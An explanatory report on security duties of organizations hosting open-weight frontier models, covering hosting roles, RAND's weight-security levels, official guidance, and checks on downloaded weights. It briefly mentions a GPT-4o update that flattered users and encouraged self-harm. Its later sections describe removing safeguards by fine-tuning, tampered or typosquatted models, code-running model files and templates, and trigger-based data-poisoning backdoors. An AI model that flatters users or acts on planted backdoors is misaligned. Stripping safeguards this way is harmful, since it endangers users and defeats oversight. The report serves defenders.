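# Security obligations of organizations that host frontier-scale open-weight AI models trained by others

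## Who hosts open-weight models, and what each host controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The company that trained a closed-weight model (the developer), such as Anthropic with Claude Opus 5.5, keeps the weights secret and offers the model only through a service. The strongest open-weight models now trail the closed ones by months. Many organizations run open-weight models they did not help train, and this report calls them hosts. They include cloud companies that sell access to the models, smaller firms that specialize in selling such access, and businesses that install the models for their own staff.

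The developer of a closed-weight model usually guards the weights, decides who may use the model and can shut it down. With an open-weight model, these tasks are split among several companies that may never have dealt with each other. Each company's security obligations depend a good deal on what it can see and do.

### What running a model involves

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Software splits the text of a request (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then runs those numbers through a long series of calculations with the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand rounds.

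The weights have to stay in fast memory, and models at frontier scale (close in capability to the strongest models of the day) have a great many of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to the repository page *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a common compression. The host has to load all the weights, even though the model uses only a fraction of them for any one token. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* describes how Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, has 896 blocks known as experts and uses 16 at a time; the next token may need a different 16. Amazon's Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion weights, but KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) puts its smallest official version at 626 gigabytes and the minimum hardware at eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center processors,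 or four of the larger GB300s.

Encryption can protect a prompt on its way to these machines, but the serving software ordinarily works on readable text. Whoever controls that software can therefore read, block or store the prompt. A downloaded model runs without any involvement from its developer.

### Why the developer cannot take a model back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way. That model is open-weight and is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the repository Hugging Face, and existing copies would still work if OpenAI stopped offering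 the file.

Updating fails for a similar reason. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only where people downstream choose to install it. The paper also describes release as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Once others run the model on their own machines, the developer can't watch for abuse or trace a harmful use back to its source.

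The developer's safeguards (measures against harmful use) also cannot be relied on once the model has been downloaded. A filter that checks prompts and answers is a separate program, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can undo them, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded a model's safeguards.

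The developer's best chance to act is therefore before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). After release, whoever runs a copy has the powers over it that Moonshot gave up. A company that sells access to Kimi can monitor its customers, update its copy and withdraw its service, much as a closed-weight developer can, but it can't do any of this for copies that others run.

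### The chain from developer to end user

The developer uploads the file to a repository, a site that stores and distributes model files, such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope. Several kinds of organization can then host the model. An infrastructure provider rents out machines on which the customer loads a model it chooses. A managed inference service loads the model itself and sells answers through an interface, so its customers have no access to the weights. A fine-tuning service trains a copy on the customer's data, and the result is called a derivative model. A self-hosting enterprise runs the model for its own staff or products, on machines it owns or rents. The end user types the prompt, often without knowing which model answers it or where that model runs.

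A single company may play several of these roles. *AWS Deployment Reference*, a guide from August 2026, describes several ways to deploy open-weight models on AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs a catalog of models that customers call through an interface. In SageMaker JumpStart, the customer picks a model by name and AWS sets it up on a dedicated endpoint. Another SageMaker option has the customer supply the weights and the serving software. On plain rented machines, the customer supplies everything and AWS is only an infrastructure provider.

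A cloud provider's restrictions on one hosting route can push customers to another. According to the same guide, AWS offered Moonshot's models in the Bedrock catalog but did not let customers import their own copies through Bedrock's Custom Model Import. A company with its own fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi would therefore have to use a route where it runs more of the system itself, and AWS would probably know less about what it was running. Microsoft, by contrast, lets customers of its Foundry platform import fine-tuned versions of popular open models and run them on the servers of Fireworks AI, a managed inference service.

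The table shows what each party can see and do in ordinary operation, simply because it holds the file or runs the server.

| Party | Prompts and answers | Weights | Identity of users | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, after release | None, outside its own service | Its original, plus any derivative that others publish | Its own customers, and hosts that sign an agreement with it | Publish a corrected version; enforce the license. Cannot patch or delete others' copies |
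| Repository | None, if it only distributes files | Every file on its site | Uploaders, and downloaders who log in | Delete a file or suspend an account. Cannot reach downloaded copies |
| Infrastructure provider | None; it sees machine load and network traffic | None, unless it supplies the file | The account holder, but not the account holder's users | Suspend the account or stop the machines. Cannot filter single prompts or patch the model |
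| Managed inference service | All, during processing; later only if it keeps logs | The copy it runs | Its direct customers, often not their end users | Filter prompts and answers, suspend customers, patch or replace the model, delete its copy |
| Fine-tuning service | The training data; prompts too, if it also runs the result | The original and the derivative | Its direct customers | Screen or refuse a job, suspend customers, delete the derivative unless the customer has taken a copy away |
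| Self-hosting enterprise | All | The copy it runs | Its own staff and users | All of the above, on its own system |
| End user | Their own | None | Themselves | Report a problem or stop using the service |

The infrastructure provider has the least precise control of any host. It may notice that a customer keeps eight processors busy day and night, but a chatbot for insurance clerks and a tool for writing malware can produce the same load. Its main remedy is to turn the machine off, which stops lawful work as well as misuse.

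Contracts can limit a host's access to customer data more than the technology does. Some managed services offer zero data retention, which means they do not store prompts and answers after replying. Such a host can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot review the text later. The model's developer may not learn what the host learns. AWS, for example, promises Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with the companies whose models they use.

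### One model, three hosts

Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared on October 23, 2026, on Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it was "not yet open weights" and that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by November 4. Until the release, Moonshot had the same control over the model as any closed-weight developer. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by November 5. After that, Moonshot had this control only over the model on its own servers.

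DeepInfra, a managed inference service, now hosts K3.1 Pro for $1.90 per million input tokens and $9.50 per million output tokens, according to its *Best Kimi K3 SaaS Tools & API Platforms* (2026), slightly less than the $2 and $10 that Moonshot charged at launch. A customer who moves from Moonshot to DeepInfra gets the same model, but a different company monitors their use of it. Together AI (2026) announced in July that it would host all of Moonshot's later open-weight models from launch. It already offered fine-tuning of K3 and zero data retention.

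In the second hosting arrangement, Microsoft sells Kimi K3, the July model, through Foundry, but Fireworks runs it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Microsoft handles identity, billing and governance while Fireworks supplies the computing. Microsoft warns in its catalog entry that customer data will leave its systems and that different compliance rules will apply. Because one company checks who the customer is and another processes the prompts, an investigation of misuse might need records from both. Microsoft may also handle filtering. *Enable Fireworks models*, an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation, describes a Microsoft guardrail that applies to these models by default.

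Customers can also send requests through a gateway, which puts another company between them and the host. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* announces a gateway that passes each request to one of several hosts, including Baseten and Fireworks, and switches automatically if one fails. Two prompts from the same conversation could therefore go to different companies.

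The third kind of host is an enterprise that rents machines and runs the model itself. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a repost of an AWS article, covers two ways of doing this for K3, and Moonshot's Hugging Face page gives the commands for K3.1 Pro. Only the enterprise reads the prompts. It also does every task that DeepInfra or Fireworks would otherwise do, starting with deciding whether to trust the download. One of Moonshot's sample commands allows code from the repository to run on the host's machine.

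Amazon is both the developer of Ergo and its largest seller. Amazon (2026) released the weights on December 1, and AWS sells the model through Bedrock. On Bedrock, Amazon has the full control of a closed-weight developer, but it has only a license over downloaded copies. One day after the release, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards deliberately bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could delete those files from its site, but neither it nor Amazon could delete copies that people had already downloaded.

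Even a strict host has limited control over who uses K3, because a customer it suspends can try another service. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* counts 11 services that sell the model. Running it without a host is much harder, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors. Users without such resources have to go through a host.

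### Where an obligation comes from

People who write about AI security often run together four things that bind a host in quite different ways.

Statutes and regulations apply whether or not the host agreed to them, and public authorities or courts enforce them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies that process personal data to take appropriate measures to secure it, and people put a lot of personal data into prompts. The EU's AI Act adds duties for a model's "provider", a legal term that does not simply mean the company running the model.

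A contract or license binds those who accept it. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a K3 license clause that requires a company running a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Ergo's license has a similar threshold for hosts. These clauses are about money, but they bring large hosts into negotiation with the developer, where the two sides could also agree on security terms. Ergo's license also bans intentionally circumventing the model's safeguards. If a host breaks this rule, Amazon can pursue it for breach of the license, but the model keeps running in the meantime.

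Official guidance is a recommendation from a public body, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that developers of open-source models and the communities around them work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and clearer security obligations. A court may still consult such guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done.

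At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, voluntarily and publicly committed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their frontier models. A company that breaks such a commitment mostly risks its reputation, unless the commitment is also written into a contract or a regulator treats it as misleading advertising.

Most of what researchers have written about hosts' duties consists of proposals, which don't bind hosts by themselves. One is the framework by Tse and colleagues, who work at the research organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Neither organization can require DeepInfra or AWS to follow it. A public promise by Z.AI to apply the framework to its own releases would be a voluntary commitment, while any parts Z.AI wrote into a model's license would bind every host that accepted the license.

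## How security frameworks for closed weights compare with guidance for hosts

Most of the detailed security frameworks for AI models are about preventing theft of the weights. An organization that hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't have that problem, because anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. Many of the controls in these frameworks still matter to a host, but often for reasons other than theft of the weights.

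*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes unauthorized access, where an intruder breaks into a system, from unauthorized use, where someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to break in to get them. Intruders can still attack a host's servers for other reasons, and customers can still misuse the service.

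### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, is the usual reference for closed weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

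SL1 is enough to protect against amateurs and untargeted attacks. It requires ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and a reputable cloud provider's data center. SL2 should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. At SL2, the organization keeps the weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated management system, logs every sensitive interaction, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

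SL3 is the first level meant to defend against insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. At this level, staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, more than one person must approve the most sensitive actions, and automated systems monitor for unusual activity.

SL4 is meant to defend against the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by having the processor work inside a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read.

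SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The weights, except for copies in production, are kept on a network with no outside connection, and an attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into a detailed standard. In a talk called *Security*, a speaker at the research organization FAR.AI guessed that most laboratories were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

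The speaker set open weights aside as "a whole other situation". RAND does much the same, saying that once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". That is true of theft, but a host could easily read too much into it. RAND also leaves out three things that make up most of a host's job: protecting a model's integrity, keeping it available, and guarding against misuse of its legitimate interface. It notes that all three are important.

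### What the EU code and the laboratories promise

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is close to RAND's SL3. They also commit to encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and guarding against insider threats.

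The Code exempts a model from these security measures if at least one model with public weights is more capable, since a thief would gain more by downloading the stronger model. Each release of a stronger open-weight model may therefore exempt more closed models.

Laboratories set their own security commitments and tie them to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects 12 of these policies as they stood in December 2025, 11 of which included security for the weights. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded state programs that use novel attacks. It also called for independent audits and tests by expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its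 weaknesses.

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for a model that crosses its first threshold for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that substantially accelerates AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate Google's own AI research teams. It added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 at that point, presumably because securing one laboratory's model achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model or has one stolen. OpenAI required layered defenses, access management, supply chain security and audits for models with "High" capability, and its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on security.

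### The controls one by one

The table lists the main controls from these frameworks and shows whether and how each applies when a host runs a model that anyone can download.

| Control | Purpose while the weights are secret | Once the weights are public | What a host can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft prevention (encrypted, isolated storage) | Keep copies of the weights from outsiders | Loses its purpose for the original model | Protecting private fine-tunes, prompts, logs and keys |
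| Insider controls | Stop an employee from taking or selling the weights | Changes | Stopping an employee from reading prompts or altering the model or its filters |
| Limits on outbound data | Catch or slow a very large file on its way out | Mostly loses its purpose | Noticing bulk theft of logs or large fine-tunes; little use for keys |
| Confidential computing | Hide the weights from whoever runs the machine | Changes | Hiding prompts from the infrastructure provider |
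| Access logs | Show who touched the weights | Keeps its purpose, with more to cover | Showing who read customer data or replaced a file |
| Query limits and screening | Stop customers from copying the model through its answers | Changes | Detecting misuse and limiting the damage from a stolen account |
| Integrity checks | Reveal tampering with the systems that guard the weights | Keeps its purpose and matters more | Revealing a swapped model or altered serving code |
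| Incident reporting | Warn management and authorities that the weights may be out | Changes | Reporting data breaches, tampering and serious misuse |

Of the security measures for closed weights, limits on outbound data lose the most value when the weights are public. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because a file of a terabyte or more is hard to move unnoticed. But a customer's fine-tune may be a small add-on file, and an access key is a line of text, so an alarm set to catch the theft of a whole model would miss both. RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output even for closed weights. Some called it an incredibly useful tool, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. A host of public weights would face the same drawbacks and get less benefit.

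A host's insider controls have to focus on different people than a closed-weight developer's do. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than the low tens. Since anyone can read public weights, the number of employees who can read the file doesn't matter to a host, but it matters a great deal who can replace the file and who can open the prompt logs.

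When a model's weights are open, confidential computing can protect the customer's prompts rather than the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it as the next step for protecting weights, though RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. Amazon states in its frontier safety policy, which METR collected, that the servers on which it trains and runs models have confidential computing properties across the fleet. A closed-weight developer wants this technology so that a cloud company, or an intruder in its systems, cannot copy the model. An enterprise that runs Kimi on rented machines has no model to hide, but may well want to hide its prompts from the company that owns the machines. A customer of a managed inference service gains less, because the service's own software has to read the prompt, and the customer would need some way to verify what that software does with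 it.

At SL3, RAND recommends blocking malicious queries and limiting how many answers one set of credentials can receive, because a customer could otherwise collect enough answers to extract or imitate the model. Nobody needs to do that with an open-weight model, since they can download it. A host might still keep the same limits to slow down a customer who is generating phishing emails, or someone using a stolen customer key.

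### What a host still has to protect

A host's most sensitive secrets belong to its customers. People put source code, contracts and medical questions into prompts, and a host that stores them builds an archive worth stealing. Zero data retention makes the archive much smaller, but billing and security records may still show who used the model and when. The logs that help a host investigate misuse are therefore also among the data it most needs to protect.

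Hosts should protect a customer's private fine-tune even though the underlying model is public. A company that has trained Kimi on its own support tickets or legal files has a model that competitors cannot download, and that model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. RAND's measures for storing and copying weights apply to the fine-tuned weights almost unchanged. The level of security should reflect how sensitive the training data are and how much harm the altered model could do.

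Credentials are perhaps the most useful secret an attacker can steal. With a customer's key, a thief can run the model at the customer's expense, and any misuse will appear under the customer's name. An administrator's credentials may give access to the logs, fine-tunes and serving software all at once. RAND lists exposed credentials among the ways to steal weights, but attackers can use them just as well to reach everything else a host protects.

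The host also has to protect the weights from tampering, even though it needn't keep them secret. An attacker with access to its storage could replace the model with a version without safeguards, or with one trained to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. Customers would see the same model name and probably similar answers. The host can detect a swap by comparing its copy with the developer's original, but it has to do this both before and after loading the model.

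Much the same is true of the serving code, which loads the model, adds standing instructions and runs any filters. An attacker can switch off a filter or send copies of prompts elsewhere without changing the weights, so a service can be unsafe even if its weights exactly match the original model's. Amazon's policy calls for protecting both a model's weights and the safeguards around it from unauthorized access. The part about safeguards still applies to Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, when it is served on Bedrock.

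### Clouds that hold both kinds of model

Some hosts need both sets of rules. AWS, for example, sells access to Anthropic's closed-weight Claude models and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models through Bedrock. A leak of the Claude weights from a cloud company's servers would do the same damage as a leak from Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required the company to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a cloud partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic's commitment does not by itself bind the partner, so the contract has to specify any controls Anthropic wants the partner to carry out. NIST's draft guidelines similarly suggest that companies supplying computing power protect the weights and talk to developers so that the protection matches the risk of misuse.

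Moonshot has published its weights, so it doesn't have the same reason as a closed-weight developer to negotiate over protecting them. A cloud company may therefore host one model under strict contractual protections against theft and another with none. For SL3, RAND recommends that code that touches the weights rely on as little outside software as possible. But hosts of open-weight models are under pressure to offer each new release quickly, which can mean installing new serving software or, as in one of Moonshot's sample commands, running code from the model's repository. If the machines that do this share administrator accounts or a network with the machines that hold Claude, an attacker could use them to reach Claude's weights. The cloud company should either separate the two sets of machines or hold both to the stricter standard.

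### Partners with access before release

An open-weight model is closed-weight until its developer publishes the weights. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose release NIST dates to August 14, 2026, shows how a developer can use the time before release. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company was concerned about harmful uses and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access and added a programming interface, and released the weights only when the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

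The partners could have tested the model in "controlled settings" on Z.AI's own machines, without receiving the weights. In that case, Z.AI kept full control and the partners mainly had to protect their accounts and findings. If a developer gives a partner the weights, the partner needs the same protection as a closed-weight laboratory, because a single leak would end the staged release early and no later safety finding could stop publication.

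Ordinary hosts can also hold weights before they are published. Together AI has promised to offer Moonshot's later models from the day of launch, and a host that makes such a promise may want the weights early to test its servers. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about two weeks after launching its own service. Any host that had a copy during those two weeks would have needed theft prevention, insider controls and limits on outbound data, and could have relaxed most of them once the weights were public. Contracts for early access should therefore specify when the secrecy ends and what happens to the copy if the developer decides not to publish.

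### What the guidance asks of hosts

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the official document whose intended scope best fits hosts. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued it in April 2024 for organizations that deploy AI systems built by others. The agencies recommend that these organizations check a model's origin and integrity, harden the servers, secure the interfaces, and log inputs and outputs. They also recommend isolating the weights and making them hard to extract, which is sensible for a vendor's secret model but largely pointless for an unmodified copy of a publicly available one.

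NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk*, which is still a second public draft from January 2025, is better suited to open weights. Its objective of protecting a model from unauthorized access applies only "if necessary", depending on whether theft would add to the risk of misuse. The draft is mainly for developers, but it briefly lists steps for others. Model hosting platforms can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for misuse, and report evidence of it. Organizations that adapt or deploy a model can start from the developer's information about risks, then add safeguards before deployment and watch for misuse afterwards.

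NIST's labels can confuse hosts. Its "model hosting platforms" are repositories such as Hugging Face, which distribute models and help people find them. A managed inference service like DeepInfra, which sees every prompt, has no entry of its own. It resembles NIST's "deployers" in some ways and its "distribution platforms" in others, since NIST wants those platforms to put safeguards around models that people can use directly. Infrastructure providers do have an entry, but it lists protecting the weights and consulting the developer, which doesn't suit public models because their weights aren't secret and there is often no developer to consult.

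In 2024, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, instead treated model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers as separate parties with different means of reducing risk, Tse and colleagues report. This at least gives hosting its own category. It also supports Tse and colleagues' argument that each party needs internal rules and oversight suited to its role, because the developer's controls are not transferred with the weights.

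China's TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. It addresses the abuse of open models, which was already a growing concern in the previous version, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to set rules, which would include telling users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. That would help hosts, which otherwise have to work these out for themselves. But TC260 gives the job of setting the rules to those who publish and share models, and focuses less on the companies that sell the models' outputs.

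Tse and colleagues give hosts the most to do. They build on a general framework for frontier AI that relies on identity checks, input and output filters, and oversight of where a model runs. These measures require control over the connection between user and model, which the developer no longer has once the weights are released. They therefore look to distribution platforms and downstream deployers for know-your-customer checks and usage monitoring, which they call the main remaining levers. For models in their middle risk category, they want both developers and hosting platforms to adopt mitigations. They also propose shared systems for early warning and incident response.

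Platform oversight is limited. When someone alters a model and uploads the result, the original's restrictions on use often get lost, and a host that loads the altered version may never see them. A host therefore has good reason to read the original model's terms as well as those of the version it downloads.

Newer US guidance covers incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US government's current term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), though the agencies say the practices may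 also apply to deployers. A host that runs Kimi as an agent could adopt most of them. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent breaks its limits without instruction from its operator or an attacker. This excludes misuse such as a customer telling a hosted model to write ransomware, which is probably a more likely problem for most hosts.

### Duties that nobody has

The guidance agrees that several parties along the supply chain share responsibility for safety, and generally that someone close to the user should watch for misuse. NIST, TC260, and Tse and colleagues all want information about a model's risks to reach the people who run it.

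The guidance is much vaguer about which company is responsible when two could do the same job. Tse and colleagues assign customer checks to platforms and deployers together without dividing the work. Where Microsoft and Fireworks share the work of serving Kimi K3, for instance, the guidance doesn't specify which of them should lead a misuse investigation, or who should reconstruct a suspicious conversation that a gateway has split between hosts.

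Another gap is when hosts should withdraw a model. If evaluators discovered that a popular open-weight model gives serious help with biological weapons, Tse and colleagues would move it into their highest risk category and call for responses across the ecosystem. They do not say who should tell the hosts, or whether a host should then stop selling access. Nor do they say who should tell hosts about a corrected version, or whether hosts should switch to it. These omissions seem strange, because a managed inference service could withdraw or replace its copy within hours.

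The guidance also does not give a host a clear duty to tell the developer about a weakness it finds, or to warn other hosts about a tampered file or a customer it has suspended. Closed-weight laboratories need such rules less, because the company that discovers a problem is usually the one that can fix it.

The documents provide no means of enforcing even the duties they do describe for hosts. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that regimes work less well when they lack capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks or enforcement. The guidance for hosts offers some requirements but very little leadership, compliance checking or enforcement. The options that the paper proposes for AI would not fill this gap as they stand,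 because they are for developers.

Some of this may change. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its areas for future work include clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for incidents.

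## Checking the weights before they are loaded

DeepInfra's customers cannot inspect the copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that handles their requests, so the host has to make sure it loaded the right file. A careful host finds the original release, compares hashes, verifies any signature, scans the files, reads any code that comes with them, loads the model on an isolated machine, tests it, and records the approval. The early steps are easy and give clear answers to narrow questions, but the later steps take more work and are less conclusive. No current check can rule out hidden behavior deliberately trained into a model of this size.

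### Finding the original release

A model's name is weak evidence of what it is. Anyone can upload models to Hugging Face, and a popular model soon has many copies that other users have compressed, fine-tuned or modified to remove refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) warn in a joint report that companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Casper and colleagues write that a long supply chain makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

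In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security showed how easy it is to pass off a tampered model as the original. It edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", which is missing one letter from the name of the real developer, EleutherAI. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

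A host should start from the developer's announcement, follow its link to the repository and note the exact revision. Uploaders can change files later, but Hugging Face gives each revision its own identifier, so a host that always requests the same revision gets the same files. If the weights come from anyone other than the developer, the host needs to know what that party changed. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to enterprises, recommends looking into the history of third-party weights, especially modified ones, though mainly to learn which rights and obligations come with them.

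### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters, and changing a single weight changes it completely. The host calculates the hash of each file it downloaded and compares it with the one the developer published. At two gigabytes a second, this takes about 12 minutes for the 1.4-terabyte version of K3.1 Pro.

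The hash comparison is only as trustworthy as the published hash. If the hash and the file are on the same page, an attacker who has taken over the developer's account can replace both, and a match then shows little more than that the download is complete.

The developer can sign the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the repository account but not the private key can't produce a valid signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. If a developer doesn't sign its models, the host can at least compare hashes from two places, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, since an attacker would have to take over both accounts to make the hashes match.

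A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly these files, not that the model behaves well. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the poisoned model, and every hash would match.

### Files that run code when opened

PyTorch, the software that most developers use to train models, traditionally saves them in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Malicious code in the file runs while a program is loading it, before anyone has sent the model a prompt, and has that program's permissions.

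Loading a safetensors file does not run code from the file, because the format stores no instructions. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. A safetensors file can still hold a backdoored model, because the backdoor can be in the weights themselves.

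PyTorch has also made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default refused files that call functions outside an approved list. But in April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that in earlier versions a crafted file could run code even with this restriction on, so a format that contains no instructions is better protection.

Researchers have found malicious files on Hugging Face several times:

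- In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models. One gave a remote machine control of any computer that loaded it, although JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it.
- In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models that had slipped past Hugging Face's scanner. Their creators had used an unusual compression format and put the malicious code near the start of a deliberately broken file, so that it ran before the error stopped the loading.
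- In April 2025, Protect AI reported that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

Protect AI's number is so much larger partly because it includes anything suspicious, not just attacks. The ReversingLabs case shows the weakness of scanners, which mostly check for known dangerous calls. A host that accepts only safetensors files from the developer's own account avoids most of this problem and can keep the scanner as a second check.

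### Code that comes with the model

The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. The code matters most for new models, because the standard serving software may not yet support their design. In that case, the developer supplies the missing code in the repository, and the host has to allow it to run.

A host can wait until the serving software supports the model. Otherwise, it should read the code in the model's repository, save that version and load only the saved copy. If the command still points to the repository, the next restart may fetch a newer version that nobody at the host has read.

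The chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, also needs checking. Some formats store it in the same file as the weights. In 2024, researchers found that a popular tool, llama-cpp-python, ran these templates without restrictions, so a model file could execute code through its template. Even a properly restricted template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation.

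The host should then load the model on a machine with no internet access, credentials or customer data, and watch for attempted network connections. Weights can't open a connection by themselves, so any attempt points to the code around them. For K3.1 Pro, this test is expensive because the test machine needs nearly as much memory as the production one. A host that has promised to offer a model on launch day will be tempted to skip this step.

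### Behaviors planted in training

Someone can also plant a backdoor through the training data. The developer's original release then contains it, and comparing hashes won't help.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

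The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text, much harder to get onto the web than 250 documents.

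The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester is unlikely to find such a backdoor by chance.

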